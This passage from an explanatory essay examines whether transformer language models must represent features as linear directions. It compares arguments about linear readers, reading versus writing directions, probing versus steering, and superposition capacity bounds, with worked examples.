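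The strength of this argument depends on which alternative linear codes are compared with. Vompa contrasts them with discontinuous codes, but a smooth nonlinear code, such as a circle for the days of the week, also turns small disturbances into small errors. Packed bits even have an advantage when disturbances are small enough, because a decoder with steep steps removes them by rounding, while a linear reading passes them on. This advantage is limited, because a neuron with a threshold can also remove small disturbances from a yes/no feature that has its own direction. Vompa also acknowledges that the connection between these results and how language models work remains speculative.

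### What the view predicts

If features are linear because linear features take the least computation to read, the preference for linear codes should be stronger for features with more readers. Suppose ten components, each at a different depth, use z₁. A model that packs z₁ must either decode it ten times or decode it once, before the earliest reader, and keep the decoded copy. If it keeps the copy, packing no longer saves space.

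The preference for linear features should also be weaker where a model has spare neurons and layers. A packed code best suits information that an early layer writes, that no component uses for many layers, and that only a few late components need. Elhage and colleagues think nonlinear compression is probably worthwhile only to save space in the residual stream across many layers. Even then, the model must finish decoding before the unembedding.

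How easily a feature can be decoded also depends on the reader. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, notes that researchers often use a linear decoder as a stand-in for what the next layer or brain area can access. This test can be too strict, since single biological neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too loose, since biological connections are sparse and a neuron may not connect to every part of a rotated code. Sparse connections are less of a concern in transformers, where a reader typically has a weight for every coordinate of the stream. But a linear decoder is too strict a test for gated MLP units, which can easily compute products of features and so reduce the advantage of storing each product along its own direction.

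A view that predicts exceptions is harder to test than one that rules them out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute. The view that linear features are the cheapest to read lies between the two. Testing it would require estimating in advance what resources a network needs to read different codes, then checking whether nonlinear codes appear where they need few.

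The closest thing to such a test so far involves Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves in random games. A probe with a hidden layer could recover the board from the model's activations, but linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues, which looked like evidence against linear features. Chris Olah nonetheless predicted that the model might represent a different set of features linearly, as Neel Nanda recounts in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. Nanda then found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this feature reached 99 percent accuracy in a middle layer, and editing the stream along the probes' directions led the model to predict legal moves for the edited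 board.

This view offers a natural explanation of the result. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so if ownership lies along fixed directions, the same readers work for both players. The model has little use for a disc's colour. If ownership and the player to move are each written as ±1, colour is their product, which no dot product can extract from two separate directions. But the result comes from one small model, and it fits equally well with the stronger claim that the architecture allows only linear features.

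## The view that linear reading forces linear features

Saurez and colleagues defend the stronger claim that linear features are necessary. Linear probes, which predict a feature from a dot product with the activations, work well for many features in many models. They argue that this follows from the transformer architecture rather than from what training happens to find. Their argument relies only on the unembedding and the value path of attention.

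### Communicable features

The claim covers features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable. Such a feature takes the same value in at least two different contexts, as "this is about France" does in a sentence that names the country and in one that mentions only the Eiffel Tower. A linear reader must also be able to recover it. For the unembedding, this means that some fixed set of weights φ, one for each vocabulary token, satisfies

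φᵀ W_U x = g(f)

in every context. Here x is the stream vector, f is the feature's value, and g is some function that turns values into numbers. If the feature is the country that a text is about, g might give 1 for France, 2 for Japan and so on.

As written, the definition is too broad, because g may give every value the same number. With φ = 0 and g = 0, the equation holds for any feature, including one the model has never stored. Saurez and colleagues presumably intend g to give different values different numbers, and the definition is useful only under that condition.

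### The theorem and its proof

According to the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, every communicable feature has a subspace of the stream (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that is the same in all contexts and contains the part of x relevant to the feature. The proof has four steps.

1. Combine the reader and the weights into one vector, w = W_Uᵀφ. The definition then becomes w · x = g(f).
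2. Take two contexts in which the feature has the same value. Their stream vectors have the same dot product with w, so the difference between them is at right angles to w.
3. Split each stream vector into a relevant part x_f and a remainder η, so that w · x_f = g(f) and η is at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues state that this split is unique.
4. Let S be the smallest subspace that contains x_f for every context expressing the feature. S depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on any single context.

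The same proof works for the value path, with W_O W_V in place of W_U. Saurez and colleagues add that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions. A yes/no feature therefore needs only one direction, while features laid out on a circle can occupy a plane.

They also show that if a feature contributes to the residual stream along a fixed direction that LayerNorm does not delete, its contribution after LayerNorm also has a fixed direction, though its size varies with the rest of the text. Because this result assumes that the feature already has a fixed direction, it shows that LayerNorm preserves linear structure but does not show that a transformer must have it.

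### What the conclusion adds to the premise

The split in step 3 is not unique. Suppose d = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (1, 5), so the reader outputs 1. One split is x_f = (1, 0) and η = (0, 5). Another is x_f = (1, 5) and η = (0, 0), and a third is x_f = (1, 10) and η = (0, −5). All three meet both conditions, because w gives the second coordinate zero weight.

The theorem's meaning depends on the choice of split. If x_f must lie along w, the split is unique, but S is then the line through w by construction. If x_f may be the whole of x, S may be the entire stream, which trivially contains the relevant information. One could also choose any fixed vector a with w · a = 1 and set x_f = g(f)a, which makes S the line through a. The proof therefore allows S to be any line not perpendicular to w.

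In every case, one fixed vector w still recovers the feature in all contexts, which is the second condition in the definition of a communicable feature. The theorem restates this condition in geometric terms, and the additional claim about where the feature's information lies does not follow from it.

The remainder η may also carry information about the feature. If x = (z, z), the reader w = (1, 0) recovers z from the first coordinate, and η = (0, z) holds a second copy. Deleting the first coordinate would leave z available to any reader that uses the second. Because η is at right angles to w, it doesn't affect this reader's output, but other components of the model may still use it.

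The bound of K − 1 dimensions has a similar weakness. Its proof picks one representative vector for each value, such as the average over all texts with that value, and K points always fit in a flat space of K − 1 dimensions. For a yes/no feature, this means only that a line passes through two points. The vectors for individual texts may scatter around the two averages in any direction that does not change the reading, and the line between the averages need not be parallel to w.

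### Which features must pass through linear maps

Saurez and colleagues build linear decodability into their definition because a transformer can affect its predictions only through the unembedding and move information between positions only through value maps. A feature that matters to the output must therefore pass through these linear maps, so the definition should cover the features that researchers care about. They also report that transformers with an MLP in place of the unembedding sometimes learned codes that a linear probe could not read, as one would expect if the linear reader is what makes features linearly decodable.

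This reply is strongest for the last layer, where the log-odds between any two tokens must be linearly accessible. But a feature can influence the log-odds without being accessible there. If the log-odds between two words should be 2ab, where a and b are ±1 features, the unembedding needs to read only the product ab, which an earlier layer has computed. The last layer need not retain a, even though changing a reverses the model's preference between the two words on every text.

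Saurez and colleagues give a further reason to expect communicable features to be more common. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the rows of the unembedding cannot all be at right angles, so tokens must share directions. They argue that it is best for each row to be a combination of a few reusable factors, such as "mammal" for both "cat" and "dog". The unembedding would then read each factor along a fixed direction. Sharing causes little interference as long as factors such as "mammal" and "European" are rarely relevant to the same text.

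The argument plausibly explains how training might organise the vocabulary, but it does not show that the architecture forces this outcome. The rows of any matrix with 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns can be written as combinations of 4,000 shared directions, in infinitely many ways. Whether any of these directions correspond to meaningful factors like "mammal" is an empirical question. The argument also compares shared factors only with a separate direction for each token, not with other ways of arranging overlapping rows.

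Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in query–key routing may lack the same invariance. A feature may affect where a head attends without being part of the information the head moves, and the key-side reading direction changes with the query. Their theorem does not cover MLP neurons either.

### Tokens as feature directions

Even if every communicable feature has its own direction, a researcher still has to find it. Saurez and colleagues propose using the model's own tokens to do this. According to their Self-Reference Property, the vector that a model produces for the token "France" is proportional to the direction of the "France" feature. They argue that the vector must have a component along that direction because the token expresses the feature, and they assume that the rest of the vector is small.

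That last assumption is strong. "France" is also a noun, a capitalised word and a country, and Saurez and colleagues subtract the average of the class tokens before using them as classifiers, to remove shared features such as "being a country". They also found that a single "Apple" token can stand for both the fruit and the company when they classify descriptions of each. A token with two prominent meanings is very unlikely to have a vector proportional to the direction of just one.

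To test the property, Saurez and colleagues took the output of each attention head in LLaMA3-8B for a class token and for texts that express the class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" for France. In the animal dataset, the texts are species names and the classes are biological groups such as mammals. They checked whether the output for the token had a higher cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) with outputs for texts from its own class than with those for texts from other classes. The caption of their figure gives the results.

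| Dataset | Attention heads in which the token is closer to its own class |
|---|---|
| Animals | 97.6% |
| Countries | 91.5% |
| Emotions | 89.6% |
| Cartoon characters | 86.0% |

The main text gives a range of 89.6 to 98.6 percent, but both ends differ from those in the caption. The text also says the token is closer to its own class than to any other class, while the figure plots its average similarity to the other classes, which is a weaker test.

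Even the lowest figure is far above the roughly 50 percent expected if the heads carried no information about the classes. This is good evidence that names and indirect descriptions have something in common inside the model. But the test only checks that one cosine exceeds another, which is weaker than the proportionality the property requires. A token could pass with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to its own class and 0.1 to the rest.

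The test also compares activations with each other and does not use the reading vector w, from which the theorem starts, so the result cannot show that a linear reader caused the alignment. Training on texts that use a country's name and its landmarks in similar ways could produce the same pattern.

Results from other models suggest that the architecture is not enough to produce linear features. GPT2-Small has the same linear interfaces as LLaMA3-8B. Saurez and colleagues classified texts by class-token directions in each model's best-performing attention head. They reached 84 percent accuracy on animals and 80 percent on companies in LLaMA3-8B, but only 25 and 29 percent in GPT2-Small. Guessing would give about 17 and 25 percent. GPT2-Small did reach 88 percent on languages, so the method can work there. A small model may not have learned much about companies. In that case the low score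 would not count against the theorem, but what a model learns would matter at least as much as how it is built.

### Reading directions without matching writing directions

A linear reader fixes a reading direction for each feature it uses. Garg and colleagues use two propositions to show how much this direction reveals about the writing direction. Their Proposition 9 provides the extreme examples described earlier, in which a feature's reading and writing directions are almost perpendicular.

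Write cᵢ for feature i's own unit vector, and λa\* and λb\* for the two shared vectors, where a\* and b\* have length 1. The writing and reading directions are

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

Suppose that λ = 3 and, for simplicity, that a\*, b\* and all the cᵢ are exactly perpendicular to one another. Then bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 for any other feature j, so every reading is exact. But each aᵢ and bᵢ has length √10, so the cosine between a feature's reading and writing directions is 1/10, which puts them 84 degrees apart. Any two writing directions have a cosine of 9/10 and are only 26 degrees apart.

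If a\* and b\* each have their own dimension, this arrangement adds only two dimensions to the stream and leaves the interference between features unchanged.

The price is longer vectors. Proposition 11 assumes that no reading or writing vector is longer than γ and that every reading is accurate to within ε. The cosine between a feature's reading and writing directions is then at least (1 − ε)/γ². The proposition also limits how closely the writing directions of different features can align, and the same limit applies to their reading directions. It gives the following angles:

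| Maximum length γ | Error ε | Angle between a feature's reading and writing directions | Angle between two features' writing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | At most 8° | At least 81° |
| 1 | 0.1 | At most 26° | At least 57° |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | At most 51° | At least 20° |
| 2 | 0.1 | At most 77° | No limit |

The familiar picture, in which each feature has a single direction roughly perpendicular to all the others, thus requires short vectors as well as linear reading. Even with a maximum vector length of 1.2, features can differ considerably from this picture.

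Normalisation gives a model some reason to keep its writing vectors short. With λ = 3 and 20 active features of value 1, the shared vector contributes 60 to the stream, while the 20 individual vectors together have a length of about 4.5. RMSNorm would then make every reading about 13 times smaller than without the shared vector. The scale it divides by would also grow in proportion to the number of active features rather than to its square root. In a LayerNorm model, however, a\* could be the direction that LayerNorm removes by subtracting the average, and then it would not affect the scale.

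Garg and colleagues use Proposition 9 to clear up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The encoder weights read each feature from the activations and the decoder weights write it back. The two often differ, and researchers have wondered which gives the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues argue that a feature has both a reading and a writing direction, so neither set of weights has to be wrong.

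### Changing the stream's coordinates

The stretching example from earlier is a special case of a more general freedom. Choose any invertible matrix M and replace the stream x with Mx. To produce the new stream, the embedding and the output weights of every layer must be multiplied by M. If each reader's weight matrix W becomes WM⁻¹, then

(WM⁻¹)(Mx) = Wx,

so every reader receives the same numbers as before. Normalisation aside, the new model computes exactly the same function. Writing directions change from a to Ma, and reading directions from b to (M⁻¹)ᵀb, which leaves every dot product between a reading and a writing direction unchanged.

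The angle between a feature's reading and writing directions can change, though. Suppose both are (1, 0), and let M add three times the first coordinate to the second. The writing direction becomes (1, 3), but the reading direction remains (1, 0) because the first coordinate still holds the feature. The two directions are now about 72 degrees apart, and the model behaves as it did before. Linear reading therefore constrains the dot products between reading and writing directions, but not the lengths of the directions within either set or the angles between them.

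Normalisation reduces this freedom, mostly to rotations and reflections. *ARO* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation consistently to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of a model with RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) covers LayerNorm by folding the mean subtraction and learned gains into neighbouring weights. If the gains instead remain as a separate number for each coordinate, there is much less freedom. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), one can then reorder coordinates and flip their signs with RMSNorm, but independent sign flips fail with LayerNorm.

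Because rotations preserve angles, an 84-degree gap between a feature's reading and writing directions would be a real property of a normalised model's weights. The final step is an exception because there is no further normalisation between the last normalised vector and the logits. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applying any invertible transformation to the unembedding vectors, and the matching inverse to the vectors they read, preserves the output probabilities.

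The linear representation hypothesis then depends on which of these changes we treat as harmless, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes it as a family of hypotheses. Han illustrates how little activations determine without their readers. After corrupting a language model, he restored its activations until their similarity to the original's was about 0.99 by a measure that ignores rotations. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's.

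### Consequences for probing and steering

A probe estimates a reading direction. Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, requires a writing direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formally defined linear representation in two ways and proved that one corresponds to probing and the other to steering. Researchers nevertheless often steer with a vector they found by probing.

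In the earlier example, x = (5, 3) held cat = 2 and happy = 3. Adding the writing direction for "cat", (1, 0), gives (6, 3), which reads as cat = 3 and happy = 3, as intended. Adding the reading direction, (1, −1), instead gives (6, 2), which reads as cat = 4 and happy = 2, so the text becomes more about cats than intended and also less happy.

The side effect also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the second coordinate by a factor of 10, the reading direction for "cat" becomes (1, −0.1), and adding it raises "cat" by 1.01 and lowers "happy" by only 0.01. Adding the writing direction still raises "cat" by exactly 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "type mismatch" in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. A probe acts on stream vectors, and adding it to a stream vector makes sense only under a particular choice of geometry.

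One solution, for vectors that a softmax reads directly, is to average the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's output probabilities, add the probe to that average, and then find the stream vector that produces the new average. Among all vectors with the desired probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. Ideally, steering "He is my" from male to female moves probability from "father" to "mother" without affecting "friend". In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe for third-person verbs in the usual way shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to", whereas the new method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

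One can also convert a reading direction into a writing direction by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies this standard result to language models. If "cat" and "happy" vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the writing direction for "cat". If the features are correlated, the result also contains some of the writing direction for "happy".

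Sadeghi and Becker tested how much the difference matters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They constructed a series of directions running from a good probe to the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a property, and compared them at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in averages than the best probe was. The best probes for truthfulness had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference in averages, while the best probes for sentiment steered about as well as it did.

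Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. As with a change of basis, steering vectors and probes transform differently. To move from model A to model B, a steering vector goes through the map from A to B, while a probe goes through the transpose of the map from B to A. Probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors computed as differences in averages kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. Most of the individual comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, and the maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

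Some features may not have a single writing direction. Researchers compute a steering vector from the differences between paired activations, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works less well when those differences point in different directions. A feature of this kind can still be communicable in Saurez and colleagues' sense. For example, if x = (z, zq), where q varies from text to text, the first coordinate always gives z, but raising z by 1 moves the stream by (1, q), a different direction for each value of q.

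## The view that a linear first step guarantees little

Saurez and colleagues' theorem leaves out MLPs, although an MLP also begins with a linear map. John Hewitt, a computer scientist, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that we can infer very little from this first step. Beginning with a linear map does not make a function more linear, and an MLP's many neurons can then approximate rather complex functions.

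Hewitt sets aside the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream can change a model's behaviour in interesting ways, but he objects to researchers citing the architecture as a reason to trust steering and similar methods. He thinks these methods should be judged on their experimental results.

### Adding a vector to the stream

People often call the residual stream linear because it is a sum of layer outputs. Hewitt argues that every network is linear in this sense. Even without residual connections, the current activation is a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

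The sum also does not make the effect of an added vector predictable, because every later layer receives a different input and so may write something different. Suppose the stream has one dimension and holds x = 1, and a later layer adds ReLU(x − 2). The layer outputs 0, so the total is 1. Adding 1 to the stream raises the total by 1, but adding 2 raises it by 3, because the layer's output also rises from 0 to 1.

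Something similar happens in real models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained at different layers worked about equally well. The shift that an early vector caused in later layers was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained there, so the early vector was not simply carried forward as a copy of them.

Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough step, so the size of the disturbance matters. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) injected random noise into LLaMA-2-7B at two scales. At 10⁻⁴, the layers acted on the noise almost linearly and its effect accumulated with depth, but at 10⁻², later layers absorbed some of it, most plausibly through their nonlinear parts. Even when the response is nearly linear, it gives no general rule for steering, because the linear map that approximates the network changes from text to text.

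*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions of the residual stream within which a model's output hardly changes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far they had to rotate the stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction before the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. In six language models, the change passed the threshold at smaller angles for directions representing concepts such as wealth and gender than for mixtures of two such directions.

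They fitted a formula that raises a disturbance's components along the two directions to a power p and takes their weighted sum. At p = 2, a disturbance of a given size has the same effect whether it lies along one of two equally sensitive directions or mixes them. The fitted p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5 percent larger than a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it complicates Hewitt's case because, although later layers do respond nonlinearly, their nonlinearity seems to favour the kind of direction that the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

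### Full-rank weights

A linear map prevents a component from reading part of the stream only if it sends some directions to zero. In an MLP with d = 768 and 3,072 neurons, the input matrix W₁ can have rank 768, and then the block can read every direction. Hewitt states this in terms of the output matrix W₂, but the argument depends on W₁.

A single attention head discards most of the stream, but a whole attention layer need not. In a standard layer, the value matrices of all the heads together form a square matrix, which Karbevski notes is almost surely invertible. Attention and MLP layers can therefore both receive everything in the stream except what normalisation removes. To use a nonlinear code, however, a block still needs neurons to decode it.

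Hewitt also denies that an MLP writes linearly, because his formula normalises the block's output before adding it to the stream. Whether a block does this depends on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the canonical block without normalisation, as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the activation function and b₁ and b₂ are constants. In that form, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream, although the activation is still a nonlinear function of the stream.

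### The guarantee at the last layer

Hewitt allows one guarantee, that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, but it does not extend to earlier layers. The logit lens, a popular method, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token scores highest there. The architecture alone does not justify this, because the middle layers are not linearly related to the last.

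*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a task on which neither the logit lens nor a version of it with a learned linear correction found the answer at any layer. Yet a two-layer MLP probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent on a control task. This doesn't prove that the model stored the answer nonlinearly, because the MLP probe was trained on the task itself, and a linear probe trained the same way might also have succeeded.

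*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much accuracy improves when a small MLP adds a correction to the residual stream before the unembedding, and treats a large improvement as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But an MLP can also correct a purely linear mismatch, so a large improvement may not indicate nonlinear encoding.

Even at the last layer, the guarantee covers log-odds rather than probabilities. Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 + α and −2 + 2α, where α is the strength of steering. The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α. But the probability of the middle token is 12 percent at α = 0, 58 percent at α = 3 and 12 percent again at α = 6, where the third token has a higher logit. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most tokens' probabilities follow such a curve in a simplified model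 whose logits respond linearly to steering, and they tested their predictions on eleven language models. So a probability that rises and then falls is not, on its own, evidence that later layers have distorted the added vector.

### A whole block as a decoder

The objection is more serious for a whole MLP block than for a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues argue that a neuron cannot select a nonlinear feature in a single step, but later components receive the combined output of thousands of neurons.

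Suppose a feature f is either 1 or −1, and the stream holds it as two numbers, b and fb, where b is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever f is. Then f = 1 appears as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and f = −1 as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Every dot product has the same average for both values of f, so no linear reader can recover it. If s is the sum of the two numbers, however,

f = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) − 1.

Two neurons can therefore decode f, and the block can write it along a new direction for later layers. A thousand such features would take 2,000 of the 3,072 neurons in the example above, or about two thirds of the block.

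Decoding also causes a delay. If the MLP in block 10 writes the code, the MLP in block 11 can decode it, so an attention layer can first read f in block 12 instead of block 11. A chain of computations that needs decoding after every step takes twice as many blocks. The construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* similarly needs extra layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes it as alternating between layers that compute logical "ands" and layers that only correct errors.

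An MLP can avoid the delay by decoding f and using it at the same time. Suppose the model needs to know whether f and another feature z, also ±1, are both 1. If f had its own direction, ReLU(f + z − 1) would be enough. With the code, the block can compute

ReLU(s + z − 2) + ReLU(−s + z − 2),

which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. This takes one extra neuron and no extra layer. If "component" means a whole MLP block, then, the second step of the argument from linear readers is false, because a block can use a feature at once without linear access to it.

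This code saves no space, since it uses two dimensions for one feature. It makes sense only if the model needs b and fb anyway. The Othello model, for example, might need disc ownership and the player to move, whose product is the disc's colour. Packing bits into one number saves space, but decoding them takes many more neurons.

How many dimensions a nonlinear decoder can save also depends on how accurate the decoding must be. For m features with at most k active, Garg and colleagues cite classical results in which about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice with a nonlinear decoder, and they prove that a linear decoder needs more if it must work for every combination of active features. Vompa shows that about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear decoder that may occasionally fail, which removes much of the nonlinear decoder's advantage. The classical decoders also solve an optimisation problem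 for each input, which is a far more powerful procedure than one MLP layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives no general figure for a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, because the required width depends on the activation function and the inputs.

### Readers that need a decoded feature

Attention values, queries and the unembedding cannot do what an MLP block does here, so an earlier block has to decode f for them.

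As with packed bits, a value map can carry the code to another position, but averaging can corrupt it. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean f = 1, but their average is (0, 0), which the decoder above maps to f = −1.

For a given key, the attention score is a linear function of the stream at the query position. A head that should attend to that key only when f = 1 therefore needs an earlier block to write f. Karbevski gives the example of a query that depends on "anger and question". No component between the preceding MLP and the attention softmax can form this conjunction from the stream at the query position, so the MLP has to compute it in advance and give it its own dimension. Queries, keys and values also have to use the same stream vector, because none of them has a separate nonlinear step.

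If this restriction hurts performance, a nonlinear query should help. Karbevski tested this in a model with 124 million parameters by replacing the query projection with a small MLP plus a direct copy of its input. The best version had 2.40 percent lower loss than the standard model. Widening the standard model's MLPs, which added 12.5 percent more parameters outside the embeddings, reduced loss by only 0.94 percent. But the best version also used a peak learning rate six times as high as the standard model's. Another version, with a less extreme learning rate and weaker regularisation, reduced loss by 1.45 percent. Karbevski did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and calls the explanation in terms of missing conjunctions speculative. The result is consistent with linear queries limiting the model, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the other training changes.

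### Decoding once for many readers

Defenders of the argument from linear readers can accept all this and reply that the computation needed for each use is what matters. If many components need a feature, it is worth decoding once and keeping along its own direction, as with packed bits.

The example above shows when this is worthwhile. The table lists the number of ReLU neurons a model needs to combine f with other features, as in the test for "f and z".

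| Number of uses | f has its own direction from the start | Decode f once, then use it | Decode f at every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

Decoding once saves neurons from the third use onwards, or sooner if the code takes more neurons to decode. If each separate use takes 15 neurons, as decoding four packed bits does, the saving starts at the second use. A single attention head or the unembedding can also be reason enough to decode f once, since neither can decode f itself.

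The reply therefore explains why widely used features should become linear even if MLP blocks are capable decoders. It gives no such reason for a feature whose only consumer is an MLP. In that case, the table shows that decoding f in place takes two neurons, while writing it out first takes three and adds a block of delay. Reading f would still take the least computation if it had its own direction, but the nonlinear code may need no extra storage if the model already needs b and fb. The reply also barely covers the layers before the decoding, where even a widely used feature could remain in a nonlinear code.

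This also means accepting Hewitt's main point, because the preference for linear features is now attributed to what is efficient in training, not to what the architecture permits. Hewitt suspects that residual connections make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, which would explain why steering works as well as it does. This puts him closer to Elhage and colleagues than to Saurez and colleagues.

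Elhage and colleagues do not think nonlinear compression would fundamentally defeat interpretability, since researchers could study the decoding neurons like any other circuit. The exception would be a model that did complex computation entirely within the nonlinear code, which they consider unlikely. Decoding f in place is a very small instance of such computation.

Testing the reply on real models requires counting a feature's readers. The natural method, looking for weights that align with the feature's direction, assumes that the feature has one. It would miss an MLP that decodes f in place, because neither neuron in the example has weights aligned with a direction for f. Researchers would instead have to change f in the input, trace which neurons respond, and check whether their combined output depends on f when no single dot product with the stream does.

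## How many linear features fit in the residual stream

A stream of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if linear readers needed every feature to be perpendicular to all the others, the stream could hold at most 4,096 features for them. A language model presumably needs far more to represent people, places, topics, grammar and much else. It would have to store the rest in nonlinear codes, and the argument from linear readers would fail for most of what the model stores. Superposition avoids this limit but introduces errors.

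The errors are unavoidable when m is greater than d. The dot products between all reading and writing directions form an m × m matrix M, where the entry Mᵢⱼ = bᵢ · aⱼ is what feature j adds to the reading of feature i when j has the value 1. Exact reading requires M to have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, even if only one feature is ever active at a time. Such a matrix has rank m, but M is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d. Linear readers can therefore read at most d features exactly, however sparse the features are.

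### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose we choose writing directions by tossing a coin to set each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two of them (their overlap) is an average of d random signs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and two vectors with that overlap are about 89.1 degrees apart.

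No other arrangement does much better on average. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that if each feature's reading responds to the feature itself with strength 1, the root mean square of the other entries of M is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

The proof again uses the rank of M. The diagonal of M adds up to m, and since M has rank d, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least m²/d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square off-diagonal entry is 0.2 percent below 1/64.

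A low average does not make every feature readable, though. The same paper gives the example of a model that reuses a set of d perpendicular directions several times. This arrangement meets the minimum average exactly, but no reader can tell apart two features that share a direction. We therefore need a limit on every overlap.

Garg and colleagues derive one in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean, covers a single pair:

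P(|aᵢ · aⱼ| > μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2).

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds the limit is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). This sum is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). Requiring it to be at most δ and solving for d gives

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

With this many dimensions, m random directions all have pairwise overlaps below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for m gives m = √δ · e^(dμ²/4), so the number of directions grows exponentially with the width d. The table uses d = 4,096 and δ = 0.01.

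| Largest overlap allowed, μ | μ in standard deviations | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.15 | 9.6 | 1 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The formula gives a minimum number of directions that is certain to fit, so its figure for μ = 0.1 can be below 4,096 even though the 4,096 coordinate axes have no overlap at all. The formula is also stricter than necessary in two ways. First, δ = 0.01 requires 99 out of 100 random draws to succeed. Any δ below 1 is enough to show that a suitable set exists, and with δ just below 1 the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Second, Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of a large overlap. At 6.4 standard deviations, its bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, about 16 times the probability under a normal distribution. Using the normal probability gives about 11,000 directions, even with δ = 0.01.

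The guaranteed number of directions passes 4,096 at μ = 0.102, and beyond that point small changes have a large effect on it. Doubling the width to 8,192 at μ = 0.1 raises the guaranteed number from 2,800 to about 78 million.

### Interference from many active features

Limiting the overlap between each pair of directions is enough for accurate reading if only one feature is active at a time. With k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1, the interference on a reading can reach kμ. For k = 20 and μ = 0.2, this is 4, four times the largest value a feature can take. The 6 × 10¹⁶ directions in the table therefore don't guarantee accurate reading.

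The interference is usually much smaller, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. For random directions and active values of 1, its standard deviation is √(k/d), as in the packed-code example. With k = 20 and d = 4,096, this is 0.07.

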